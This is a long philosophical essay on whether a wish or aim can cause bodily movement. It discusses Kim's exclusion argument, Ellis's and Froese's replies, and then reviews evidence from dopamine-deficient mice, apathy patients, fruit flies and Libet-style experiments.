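Davidson's account of action requires that a wish can cause a movement. But if nerve signals and hormones are enough to make the player's heart race, it is hard to see what her wish to win adds. Philosophers used to ask how an immaterial mind could move a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, most now reject immaterial minds and ask how mental properties could be relevant to what the body does. In Dretske's example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass, which would have broken whatever her words meant. Similarly, some activity in the player's brain might speed up her heart without it mattering that this activity is a wish to win.

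### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument, which applies to the player as follows:

1. Her wish to win is enough, in the circumstances, to speed up her heart.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some activity in her brain and nerves is also enough to speed up her heart.
3. Her wish is not identical with this activity.
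4. An event can't have two separate sufficient causes unless it is overdetermined, like the death of someone whom two bullets hit at the same moment.
5. The change in her heart rate isn't overdetermined in that way.

These claims can't all be true. Kim kept causal closure, the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and concluded that a mental state must either be physical or cause nothing.

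The ban on a second sufficient cause is the most disputable part of the argument. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's statement of it and objects that he never explains precisely what overdetermination is, or what makes a cause "complete" and "independent". Two bullets that hit the same victim are independent because either could have missed while the other hit, but a wish and the brain activity that carries it aren't independent in this sense.

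The argument may also exclude too much. The movements of molecules in the player's heart are enough to move her blood, yet nobody concludes that the heart doesn't pump. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table can crush something that no single molecule could. He thought the competition arose between two properties of the same thing, such as being a wish and being a certain pattern of neural firing. So pointing out that a whole brain can do things no neuron can doesn't answer Kim.

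The simplest response is to identify the wish with the brain activity, which makes the wish a physical cause. Ellis calls this the "easy way out" but rejects it, partly because explaining what caused a brain event doesn't explain why the event is conscious. But that is a problem about consciousness, and Ellis believes in purposes that nobody is conscious of. Hanna objects that the identity saves mental causation only by turning it into something else. This seems too strong, since discovering that water is H₂O didn't show that something other than water puts out fires. Kim himself came to think that beliefs and desires could be reduced to the physical, although the way experiences feel could not.

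Multiple realisability is a better reason to resist identifying the wish to win with the firing of particular cells. If other cells could carry the same wish tomorrow, the wish can't simply be the firing of the cells that carry it today.

### Ellis's argument from background conditions

In the interview, Ellis and Maruszewski discuss the two steps that persuaded Ellis. The first is that any of several sets of parts, *x*, *y* or *z*, could carry a pattern *A*. Ellis concedes that this isn't enough, because on any given occasion only one of them, say *x*, carries the pattern, so the causal power seems to belong to *x*.

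For the second step, Ellis borrows from two other philosophers. Robert Francescotti argued in the late 1990s that when *A* is necessary or sufficient for an effect, the pattern itself has this status, regardless of which parts carry it. John Mackie had argued that a cause is necessary and sufficient for its effect only if we assume certain background conditions. Ellis adds that a self-organising system can rearrange these conditions so that *y* takes over when *x* fails.

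Ellis and Newton state the claim most exactly in a passage of their 2010 book that Hanna quotes. They say that if we hold fixed all the background conditions except those the pattern controls, the pattern is necessary and sufficient for the outcome, but no particular set of parts is.

Suppose that two groups of cells in the player's brain, *x* and *y*, can each carry her wish to win, *A*. Normally *x* does so. If *x* falls silent, a switching mechanism, *s*, brings in *y*. Writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive, we have:

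*y* = *s* × (1 − *x*)

*A* = *x* + *y*

heart rate = 70 + 15 × *A*

An experimenter could then intervene in several ways. In the last row, she silences *y* directly, which overrides the first equation.

| Intervention | *x* | *s* | *y* | *A* | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| Silence *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| Silence *x* and disable the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
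| Silence *x* and *y* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The heart rate follows *A* in every row. Silencing *x* alone doesn't change the heart rate while the switch works, so it doesn't follow *x*. In this sense, Ellis thinks the pattern, not the particular cells, is necessary and sufficient.

The example is invented. The real evidence for such switching comes from recovery after a stroke, which can take months, so it doesn't show that a wish could move from one group of cells to another in the few minutes before a match. The equations would also fit a building with two water pumps and a pressure switch that starts the second pump when the first one fails. If the argument shows that the wish has causal power, it shows that the pumping has the same kind of power, so that power can't be what makes something an aim.

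### Sufficient conditions that bring others with them

Ellis's 2014 paper sets up the problem with the principle that if some combination of conditions is sufficient for an outcome, no other condition can be necessary for it. As stated, this is false. A burning wick is sufficient to melt the wax around it, and heat is necessary for wax to melt. Both are true because a burning wick gives off heat. The candle is also a counterexample to the paper's converse principle, that if some conditions are necessary, no others can be sufficient.

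A corrected version would be that if some conditions are sufficient for an outcome, anything that could be missing while those conditions hold is not necessary for it. This still counts against dualists who think the player's brain could be exactly as it is without her wanting anything. If they are right, and her brain activity is enough to speed up her heart, her wish can't be necessary for that effect.

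The corrected principle doesn't contradict Ellis's claim that, under the given circumstances, a process is inseparable from the parts that carry it. If *x* can't be active in those circumstances without *A*, then *x* can be sufficient for the racing heart even though *A* is also necessary.

But this does little to help him, because something can be necessary for an effect without helping to cause it. If nothing could melt wax without also making smoke, smoke would be necessary for melting in this sense, even though it wouldn't melt the wax. The correction also leaves Kim's argument intact, since that argument limits how many sufficient causes an event can have and doesn't concern necessary conditions.

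### The physical causes of the switch

The example can be rewritten without mentioning the wish at all:

heart rate = 70 + 15 × (*x* + *s* × (1 − *x*))

This predicts the same heart rate as before when the experimenter silences *x* or disables the switch. We need only add a term for the direct silencing of *y* to cover the last row of the table. A sceptic can therefore say that *A* was just an abbreviation. The switch from *x* to *y* has physical causes, like everything else. When *x* falls silent, signals to other cells change, and those cells respond.

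Ellis doesn't deny any of this. But then "the whole rearranges its parts" could be shorthand for the parts rearranging one another.

He answers that the process is inseparable from its parts but not identical with them. On each occasion, it is therefore necessary and sufficient for whatever the parts are necessary and sufficient for. He compares it with a sound wave passing through a wooden door. The wave, he says, makes the particles of wood conform to its pattern, but the door doesn't cause the wave. Yet each particle moves because its neighbours push it, and the outermost ones move because the air pushes them, so the wave isn't a further push. If *A* has its power on each occasion only because *x* has it, Kim can say that *x* is the actual cause.

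### Causes as things that make a difference

Ellis needs an account of causation on which a cause doesn't have to be a further push. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo thought the redness had a better claim to be the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what was needed and leaves out what wasn't. The player's wish is like the redness, and the activity of *x* is like the scarlet.

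James Woodward developed a more general account in which, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Scientists already reason this way when they silence some cells and see what happens, so the account requires no special kind of causation for minds.

However, it doesn't support everything Ellis says. If one gunman shoots a man while another stands by in case the first misses, the first can't defend himself by saying the victim would have died anyway. In the same way, *x* speeds up the player's heart even though *y* was ready to take over. Woodward's method gives the right result here because it keeps *y* at its actual value of 0 while changing *x*, and the heart rate then falls to 70. So *x* and *A* both make a difference, and it would be wrong to say that the pattern is a cause and the cells aren't.

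On this view, the exclusion argument is mistaken because the wish and the cells are not rival causes. The same event can have one cause that we describe in detail and another that we describe in outline, and this is not a coincidence like two bullets arriving together. Which cause explains more depends on what we want to explain. The player's wish may explain why her heart sped up, but it may not help explain why one interval between beats lasted 0.706 seconds rather than 0.708. For that, the exact activity of the cells may matter.

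One objection from Kim's defenders is that nobody can intervene on *A* while leaving *x* and *y* alone, because *A* consists of the activity of *x* and *y*. Woodward replies that when we change something, we shouldn't try to hold fixed what makes it up. A critic may think this assumes that the pattern can be a cause, which was the point in dispute.

The other objection is that making a difference isn't enough for causation. Kim thought that a real cause produces its effect, and that "her heart wouldn't have raced if she hadn't wanted to win" could be true without her wish producing anything. *Mental Causation Is Not Counterfactual* (Han, 2018) also defends the exclusion argument against solutions that rely on counterfactuals like this one.

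The demand for production looks too strict when applied to the player's heart. Central command speeds up the heart mainly by reducing activity in the vagus nerve, which normally slows it. Nothing travels from the missing signals to the heart, so if every cause had to pass something on to its effect, this reduced activity wouldn't cause the faster heartbeat either. A defender of Kim could accept this and say that only the heart's pacemaker cells produce the beat, but then much of physiology would no longer be about causes.

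According to the difference-making reply, an aim can be a cause without adding a new physical force. It is then an empirical question whether the player's wish to win is such a cause, and the race experiments don't settle it.

### Hanna's appeal to what no computer can calculate

Hanna says that Ellis and Newton's theory solves Kim's problem, but he thinks their account of mind and body risks collapsing into the reductive physicalism they reject. He argues that if the special organisation of living things were only a computable function in the mathematics of complex systems, the mental could follow logically from the physical. This is one reason he proposes that living, purposive processes are not Turing-computable.

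The proposal is hard to test. Any finite record, such as a list of every heartbeat in the player's life, is computable in the trivial sense that some program could print it. Only an idealised process with infinitely many possible inputs or steps could be uncomputable, and no finite set of observations would prove that an animal contained one. Hanna stresses that the mathematics of living systems is non-linear, meaning effects aren't proportional to causes. But computers routinely approximate non-linear equations, including those for the weather.

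Uncomputability would not be peculiar to life either. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can have an uncomputable solution even when its starting conditions are computable. They constructed those conditions specially, but the equation describes waves and involves no purposes. The starting conditions also fix the solution completely, which shows that something can be uncomputable and still have sufficient causes. Kim could therefore accept that the player's brain was uncomputable without changing his argument.

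In *Embodied Minds in Action*, Hanna and Maiese (2009) give a separate argument that doesn't mention computability. They hold that our minds are structures of the whole living body, extending out to the skin. They conclude that these minds have causal power because they are alive and organismic life has causal power. But a living thing can have causal power without each of its properties contributing to every effect. The redness of the player's heart, for example, doesn't help it move her blood.

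### Irruption theory

Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, instead gives up causal closure in his irruption theory, published in 2023. Cea (2023), in *On motivating irruptions*, quotes Froese's complaint that there is "no conceptual room" for motivation if a non-motivational property of the body produces all the effects. Froese was criticising the idea that global patterns in the brain control their parts, so his complaint applies to Ellis too. In an interview, *The irruption theory* (Froese and Koroma, 2024), he says that if a purely physical account can explain what happens, we need not appeal to what is good for the system. He therefore accepts something close to Kim's exclusion principle and looks for a gap in the physical causes.

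As Cea summarises it, the theory starts from three axioms: motivations make a difference that isn't reducible to the difference the body makes, nobody can measure how motivations make this difference, and the body's physical state doesn't completely determine motivated behaviour. Froese uses these axioms to hypothesise that the more motivated an activity is, the less the body's physical state determines it. An "irruption" is the resulting increase in unpredictability.

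Froese connects irruptions to behaviour by further assuming that the body amplifies them from a microscopic scale until they can affect what it does, and that it responds to them in a way that suits the situation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes the theory as holding that consciousness has its influence where physics permits several futures. Ellis had already rejected this kind of appeal to quantum physics. He argued that even if causal closure fails for the smallest events, it still holds at the larger scale of the mechanisms with which conscious processes reliably correlate. Froese's idea of amplification is a reply to this objection, but it needs a mechanism that carries the effects of motivation up to the larger scale without losing them in ordinary noise.

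Froese proposes to detect irruptions through entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It measures how uncertain we are about which state a system will be in:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each state. If four patterns of brain activity are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy is lower, about 1.36 bits, because we can usually guess which pattern will occur.

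### Whether raised entropy is a sign of motivation

Psychedelic drugs raise the entropy of brain signals, and deep anaesthesia lowers it. Froese concedes that the psychedelic findings are hard to interpret, because the drugs intensify awareness and may also make people work harder to cope with the experience.

Froese gives more weight to a 2021 study by Boncompte and colleagues, in which people did a cognitive task while the anaesthetic propofol slowly made them lose consciousness. The complexity of their brain activity fell when they stopped doing the task properly, but in those who managed to keep going, it rose higher than it had been when they were fully awake. He takes this to suggest that complexity reflects mental effort more than awareness.

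That is suggestive, but the people who kept going may also have reacted differently to the drug. The study's title reports a non-linear relation between complexity and sedation, so a direct effect of propofol might explain some of the rise. If effort does increase complexity, it could do so by ordinary physical means, such as activating more of the brain.

Entropy can rise without any motive. A psychedelic drug acts on receptors in the brain, much as the patient's tablet acts on her arteries, so the extra entropy seems to be merely caused. Feehly, in *Consciousness may be more than the brain's output*, mentions two other physical explanations for the bursts that accompany effort: heat from the brain's metabolism and unmeasured physical variables. Froese himself warns against reading too much into fluctuations that have the same form at every scale, since earthquakes show a similar pattern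 and he doesn't think there is consciousness deep in the earth.

Unpredictability also does not imply a lack of physical causes. A computer's pseudorandom number generator can produce a sequence with almost the highest possible entropy, although its program and starting number determine every digit. To show that the player's wish had made her brain activity less determined by physical causes, an experimenter would have to show that the activity remained unpredictable given the brain's complete physical state. Scalp electrodes record only a tiny part of that state.

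Even if irruptions occur, Cea argues, they may not do what Froese needs. An undetermined event in the player's brain might be mere luck. Froese's answer relies on a model of a neural network that alternates between two phases:

1. A reset puts the network into an arbitrary state.
2. The network settles into a stable state, and its connections change so that it is more likely to return to states it has visited before.

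Over many rounds, the network settles into states that satisfy more of its constraints at once. Froese suggests that motivations could provide the resets. But as Cea points out, the network improves entirely because of its structure, dynamics and history, none of which need be motivational. The exclusion problem therefore returns. Cea makes the same criticism of Barrett's suggestion that organisms harness a physical tendency to produce entropy as fast as possible, since it would still be unclear what a desire added to that tendency.

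The difficulty is worse if we ask what difference the content of an aim makes. An arbitrary reset has no direction, so a wish to win and a wish to lose could cause the same reset, and the player's history would determine what she did next. Froese says something similar in the interview, where he describes intention as opening a space of possibilities and past interactions as shaping the action that follows. But a motivated movement has the form it does because of its aim, and irruption theory seems to explain only why something changed.

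Cea recommends a theory in which psychological and physical causes work at several levels and neither replaces the other. He cites researchers who think the experience itself, as well as the drug's action on the brain, contributes to the benefits of psychedelic therapy. They may well be right, but Kim would ask the same question about the experience, and recommending several levels of explanation doesn't answer it.

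*Irruption and Absorption* (2024) extends Froese's theory by adding a reverse influence, from the body to the mind, which is supposed to reduce variability. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a rise in entropy can count as irruption and a fall as absorption. To test it, researchers would need to predict which should occur before looking at the data.

It has also become less clear how separate the mind is supposed to be from matter. Closer To Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory*, a summary that Froese verified in February 2026, calls subjective states a distinct aspect of reality that interacts with matter. Feehly says the distinction concerns how we know about mind and matter, not what they are. If they are one thing that we know in two ways, the mind doesn't need a gap in the physical causes to act through. If they are distinct, the theory still has to explain how one affects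 the other.

In the 2024 interview, Froese said his group was still developing a method of looking for one possible signature of consciousness, a kind of asymmetry in brain activity. A simpler test would be to give people the same task and the same dose of any drug, match their movements, and vary only how much they cared about the result. If caring more didn't raise entropy, that would count against the theory. If it did, the result would fit Froese's view, but also the view that caring is a physical process that makes brain activity more varied.

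## Whether movement starts from within: evidence from animals and patients

Where a movement starts and whether it serves an aim are separate questions. A seizure can start inside the brain without any outside trigger and make a person's arms jerk, but she isn't moving them for any purpose. A patient who squeezes a handle because a doctor asks her to is responding to something outside her, yet she squeezes it in order to do as he asked.

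| | Serves an aim | Serves no aim |
|---|---|---|
| Starts without an outside trigger | The player wakes early and gets up to train | A seizure makes someone's arms jerk |
| Starts with an outside trigger | A patient squeezes a handle when a doctor asks | A knee jerks when a hammer taps it |

Ellis needs cases like the player getting up to train. Such cases are hard to establish. The player may have got up because she was hungry or heard a noise, and nobody can remove every stimulus from an animal's life. But experimenters can keep an animal's surroundings the same and change something inside it.

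### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled the gene for an enzyme that cells need to make dopamine. The enzyme also helps to make noradrenaline, so they restored it in the cells that use noradrenaline. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped feeding. Without treatment, they die at about three weeks of age, according to Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*.

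Zhou and Palmiter then injected the mice with L-DOPA, which cells can turn into dopamine without the missing enzyme. Within a few minutes, the mice were moving and eating more than ordinary mice. The nerve cells that usually make dopamine, and their connections, had developed more or less normally, so faulty connections probably weren't the problem. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, says that daily treatment restores activity and feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can study these mice with and without dopamine.

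The mice had food before the injection, so the presence of food isn't enough to make a mouse eat. But this doesn't make dopamine an aim. A car with a flat battery won't start either, but the battery doesn't determine where the driver wants to go. The untreated mice might have failed to eat because their bodies didn't register a shortage, they no longer liked food, or they couldn't move well enough. Other experiments help distinguish these explanations.

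Drugs that leave the body short of usable glucose normally make a mouse eat. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) reports that mice without dopamine adjusted their blood glucose in a broadly normal way but didn't eat. So the body could detect and counteract the shortage without the mouse eating. This is awkward for anyone who treats homeostasis and hunger as one kind of purpose, as Ellis tends to, because homeostasis can continue without hunger.

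The mice also still like sweet things. According to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease*, they clearly prefer sugar solution to water.

Caffeine can get mice without dopamine moving and feeding, so their trouble isn't simply a lack of movement. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, gave these mice one lever that produced food and another that didn't. On L-DOPA, the mice learned to press the food lever as well as ordinary mice, but on caffeine they showed no preference for it. Caffeine seems to have made them active without directing their activity towards the food.

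The mice could still learn about food, however. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) reports that mice that lacked dopamine but were given caffeine learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after an injection of L-DOPA.

Palmiter thinks dopamine helps the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, to send a signal that permits goal-directed behaviour. This fits the evidence better than the idea that dopamine itself drives the behaviour. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* says that restoring dopamine in the striatum to 10% of its usual level is enough for normal feeding. However, *Reduced Cortical Pyramidal Neuron Membrane Excitability and Synaptic Function in Parkinsonian Mice* reports that the lack of dopamine makes receptors in such mice unusually sensitive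 to it. That could explain why so little is enough, and why the mice in 1995 ate more than ordinary mice after their injection.

More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that dopamine-deficient mice starve simply because they don't want the food beside them. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) studied adult mice that had survived on regular L-DOPA. A day after the last dose, dopamine in the striatum is below 2% of its usual level, yet six of these mice were roughly as active at night as six ordinary mice. Three days after the last dose, they still became more active when the lights went out. They spent about as long at their food as ordinary mice but ate less of it. The researchers fed them a soft gel because they have difficulty eating hard pellets, so difficulty eating, rather than a lack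 of desire for food, may explain part of the original starvation.

Fujita and colleagues also gave the mice haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. It stopped ordinary mice from eating for three hours, but had no significant effect on how often or how long the mice without dopamine ate. The researchers suggest that these mice had developed some other mechanism to compensate. If so, their brains kept an activity going by another means after losing a part, which Ellis and Newton take to be the mark of a purposeful system.

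### Panksepp's SEEKING system

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that mammals have several inborn emotional systems. One of these, which he called SEEKING, depends heavily on dopamine and makes an animal explore and look for what it needs. In the interview with Ellis and Maruszewski, Ellis says Panksepp showed that the emotional brain starts motivated processes independently of external rewards and punishments.

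Much of the evidence comes from electrical stimulation. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into certain parts of their own brains. Researchers first took these areas to be pleasure centres. But Panksepp noticed that during stimulation the animals sniffed, moved forward and investigated things as if they expected to find something, unlike animals enjoying a meal. He concluded that the current had aroused the urge to search.

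If "reward" means pleasure, there is fairly good evidence that SEEKING is independent of it. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between nerve cells. They wanted sweet food more than ordinary mice did, but did not react to the taste of sugar as if they liked it more. Conversely, *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports that mice without dopamine still came to prefer a place where they had received morphine, if they were given caffeine or L-DOPA during the test.

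Behaviourists, however, define a reward as anything that makes an animal repeat the behaviour that produced it. The current was a reward in this sense, since the rats kept pressing the lever to get it. Behaviourists could therefore accept everything Panksepp observed about sniffing and still explain the lever-pressing by reinforcement.

Brain stimulation is also poor evidence that seeking starts from within, because the current comes from outside, like the nurse's injection of adrenaline that speeds up a heart. Stimulation shows that certain circuits can produce seeking, but not what normally activates them.

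Mice fed at the same time every day provide better evidence, because they become active before the food arrives, so that day's food can't have started the activity. In *Dopamine receptor 1 neurons in the dorsal striatum*, mice with dopamine only in the dorsal striatum showed no appreciable anticipation after a week of regular meals, but developed it later. Hunger and a bodily clock set by past meals probably cause this activity. Outside events therefore helped to shape it, but none had to trigger it on the day.

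Linking SEEKING too closely to dopamine also causes problems. In the 2017 study, the mice without dopamine explored less: only one of the six hung from the wire top of its cage, while all the ordinary mice did. Yet the same group had earlier found that such mice became hyperactive in an unfamiliar place three days after their last dose, when they had almost no dopamine left. Running around may not be the same as exploring, but Panksepp's supporters would need a way to distinguish them.

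### Patients who act only when someone asks

Damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, can leave a person almost inactive. She may sit for hours without starting anything, then carry out a task well when asked. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* classes it as behavioural apathy and distinguishes it from a loss of feeling and from difficulty making plans.

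Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, suspected that these patients had lost the process that turns an expected reward into activity. They tested the patients on two hand-grip tasks. In one, the patients had to squeeze at different strengths on instruction. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients followed the instructions but did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake, so weak muscles can't explain the result.

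Schmidt and colleagues call the first task externally driven and the second self-driven. These labels are a little misleading, because the experimenters' offer of money is also an outside prompt. Unlike an instruction, though, the offer only works on someone who wants money. The experiment therefore tests whether what a person stands to gain affects her effort, not whether she can start moving without a prompt. The patients presumably meant to do as the experimenters asked, so the instructed squeezes weren't mere reactions. They could evidently still act on an aim when someone else supplied it.

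In healthy people, this link between reward and effort doesn't require awareness. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, found that people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't report how much was at stake. This fits Ellis's view that purposes can be unconscious. A sceptic could reply that pictures of money trigger stronger squeezes by habit. Researchers could test this by making the money worthless to people beforehand, much as experimenters spoiled the rats' pellets.

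People with auto-activation deficit don't squeeze harder for more money, and *Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports the same of people with major depression, although emotional arousal did make the depressed patients squeeze harder. They also felt that they had tried harder when more money was at stake, so a feeling of effort is an unreliable sign that the reward affected the movement.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with profound apathy after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. Tests of his eye movements showed that he was insensitive to rewards, and treatment that boosted dopamine reversed this. This is a single case, but it resembles what happened to the mice after L-DOPA. In both cases a drug acts chemically on the brain, but the drug doesn't determine, for example, which lever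 a mouse will press. The most natural description is that the drug puts the brain in a state in which the animal's own aims can affect what it does.

Psychologists often say that motivation starts and energises behaviour, but these two effects can occur separately. In *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation*, activity in one of the brain's dopamine systems before a squeeze was related to its peak force, but not to how quickly it began. *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease* reports a similar separation in patients who were offered rewards for squeezing. Their dopamine medication increased peak force by an average of 2.5% of each patient's maximum, although the extra force brought no extra reward. Once apathetic patients had accepted an offer, they squeezed as hard as patients without apathy.

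Utilisation behaviour is a disorder that looks like the reverse of auto-activation deficit. Ellis describes patients who pick up a coffee cup and drink when they see one, or lie down when they see a bed. He attributes this to a lack of the inhibition that normally stops people from carrying out every action they imagine. These movements look purposeful, but a patient who lies down whenever she sees a bed may not be tired or want to rest. The stimulus seems to start an action that usually serves an aim, whether or not the patient has that aim now.

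### Flies that turn in an empty white drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tried to keep the outside stimulus constant. They glued each of 13 fruit flies to a small hook in the centre of a plain white drum 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings and try to turn, but it couldn't go anywhere or change what it saw. A meter recorded the twisting force of each attempted turn for 30 minutes. Flies in two comparison groups, also of 13 each, could rotate the drum around them by trying to turn. The drum wall had a single stripe for one group and an even pattern for the other.

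The flies in the white drum kept turning even though what they saw never changed. The researchers wanted to know whether this was just noise in the nervous system. If turns happened at random at a constant average rate, long pauses between them would be very rare. The flies made too many long pauses for that. In two of the groups, including the one in the white drum, the pauses roughly followed a power law:

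frequency of a pause of length *t* ∝ 1 / *t*^μ

Here μ was between 1 and 3. The two patterns differ greatly for long pauses. The table shows how common a pause is compared with a pause half as long, if random turns happen once a second on average and μ is 2.

| Pauses compared | Turns at random | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds and 1 second | 37% | 25% |
| 4 seconds and 2 seconds | 14% | 25% |
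| 8 seconds and 4 seconds | 1.8% | 25% |
| 16 seconds and 8 seconds | 0.03% | 25% |

An excess of long pauses doesn't rule out noise, because a random process whose average rate also varies at random can produce one. Maye and colleagues therefore shuffled each fly's pauses, changing their order but not their lengths. If only the lengths mattered, shuffling should not have changed their measure of the pattern. It did change the measure for the flies, but the results for a simulated process with a randomly varying rate were consistent with order making no difference. The timing of a fly's turn therefore seems to depend partly on the timing of earlier ones.

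From this and further tests, they concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator" that generates turns by largely deterministic rules. Small differences in the brain's state grow quickly, so nobody can predict exactly when the next turn will come. They say this makes genuine spontaneity a biological trait even in flies, which is a big claim for a process that might have sufficient physical causes at every step. They also had no working model of the initiator. They could adjust a simulated fly to produce realistic-looking turns or the right mathematical signature, but not both.

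The study also included only flies that flew for 30 minutes without stopping and made at least 300 turns, so its results may not apply to less active flies. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) later made a similar case for spontaneity using a simpler choice, between a bright and a dark passage. About 70% of the flies took the bright one. They attribute the differences in choice partly to spontaneity and partly to the character of individual flies.

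None of this shows that the turns serve an aim. The heart's pacemaker cells generate activity from within, with variable gaps between beats, and nobody thinks they are searching for anything. Maye and colleagues offer a reason to think the flies were searching. Power-law pauses with μ near 2 are an efficient way to search for things that are few and scattered, and a fly on a hook probably wants to escape. But being stuck on the hook may have started the search, even if nothing outside the fly triggered each turn. It would help to know whether the pattern changes when a fly has just eaten or can smell food.

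### Ellis's argument from a third of a second

Ellis thinks perception itself starts from within. His argument in Ellis's 2014 paper goes roughly as follows:

1. When a new object appears, the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, becomes active.
2. The parietal lobe, which is active when we are conscious of an image, doesn't become active until about a third of a second later.
3. The two lobes are next to each other, and nerve impulses travel at about 100 miles an hour.
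4. An impulse from the occipital lobe would therefore arrive almost at once, so it can't be what activates the parietal lobe.
5. Instead, emotional and frontal areas set the parietal lobe searching for something that matters to the organism. We see the object when this search matches what has arrived from the eyes.

Ellis is right that travel time can't explain the delay. At 100 miles an hour, or about 45 metres a second, an impulse would cross 5 millimetres in about a tenth of a millisecond. In a third of a second, it could travel 15 metres. Even a very slow fibre carrying signals at 1 metre a second would need only 5 milliseconds.

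Occipital activity could still be the cause. A kettle takes a few minutes to boil, although the current reaches it almost instantly. Cells in the occipital lobe have to pick out edges, colours and movement, and they exchange signals many times. If each exchange took 10 milliseconds, about 33 of them would fill the third of a second.

The second step is doubtful too. Ellis relies on studies from 1974 to 1989, and in 2025 was still citing the neuroscientist Carl Aurell's work from the 1980s. Judging by its title, one of the studies, by McHugh and Bahill, is about learning to follow a predictable moving target without delay, which would be better evidence for anticipation than for a time gap between two lobes. Later recordings in monkeys and people suggest that parietal and even frontal areas begin to respond within a few hundredths of a second of the visual cortex. A large electrical wave,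 strongest over the parietal part of the scalp, does appear after about a third of a second when something is rare or relevant to a person's task. Researchers disagree about whether this wave reflects becoming aware of the object or a later process, such as preparing to report it.

In the interview, Ellis warns that scalp electrodes measure timing well but make it hard to know which area a signal comes from. That counts against his own argument, which depends on attributing signals to two neighbouring areas. His account also seems inconsistent about when the parietal lobe becomes active. The 2014 paper says that this happens a third of a second after the occipital lobe becomes active, but also that the frontal lobe has already activated the parietal lobe before the occipital lobe processes the stimulus. Perhaps he means two different kinds of activity.

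Even if Ellis were right about the timing, a stimulus would still start the process. He says the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, first signals to the emotional areas that something potentially important has appeared. So the search is a response to this signal, although the organism's needs help determine what counts as important.

His evidence does support the more modest claim that what we are looking for affects what we see. People notice an object more readily if they expect it, and often miss something obvious when attending to something else. The player searching her bag for her boots will probably spot a bootlace before she notices an old receipt. But a sudden bang will get her attention even if she isn't listening for anything.

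### Libet, Schurger and movements at no particular time

In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot going round a clock face and reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Libet averaged the electrical activity recorded from their scalps before many movements. A slow build-up called the readiness potential began about half a second before the movement, while the reported urge came about a fifth of a second before it.

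The psychologist Daniel Wegner took this to support his view that conscious choice is an illusion. Ellis replies that people imagine a movement before they make it, and that imagining it activates nearly the same parts of the brain. He thinks the early activity comes from imagining the movement, and that the choice comes when the prefrontal cortex stops holding the movement back. This allows for what Libet called a veto. Later experiments support the possibility of a veto, since people could still cancel a movement after the build-up had begun, until about a fifth of a second before they would have moved. But the experiments don't show that the build-up reflects imagining, and the decision to cancel might also have unconscious causes.

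Whether brain activity comes before awareness matters less for motivation than for conscious free will, because the player's wish to win could start a movement before she notices it. But Ellis can't easily accept that the movement starts from something other than an aim.

Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed such an explanation in 2012. In their model, a quantity *x* in the brain drifts up and down, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold:

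change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × Δ*t* + noise

*I* is a steady input representing the person's general readiness to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back as it rises, and Δ*t* is a short time step. Suppose *I* is 0.1, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.2 and the person would never move, but noise will eventually push *x* above 0.3.

This could explain the readiness potential without assuming that it starts with a decision. Researchers usually average recordings from the half-second or so before each movement, which selects the occasions when *x* happened to rise. Averaging the height of the sea just before each wave that splashes over a wall would also show a smooth rise, even though nothing half a minute earlier had determined that a wave would come over. To test the model, Schurger and colleagues sometimes interrupted people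 with a click and asked them to move at once. The fastest responses tended to follow activity that had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential, as the model predicts. This is good evidence that random drift matters, but it doesn't show that the readiness potential consists only of drift.

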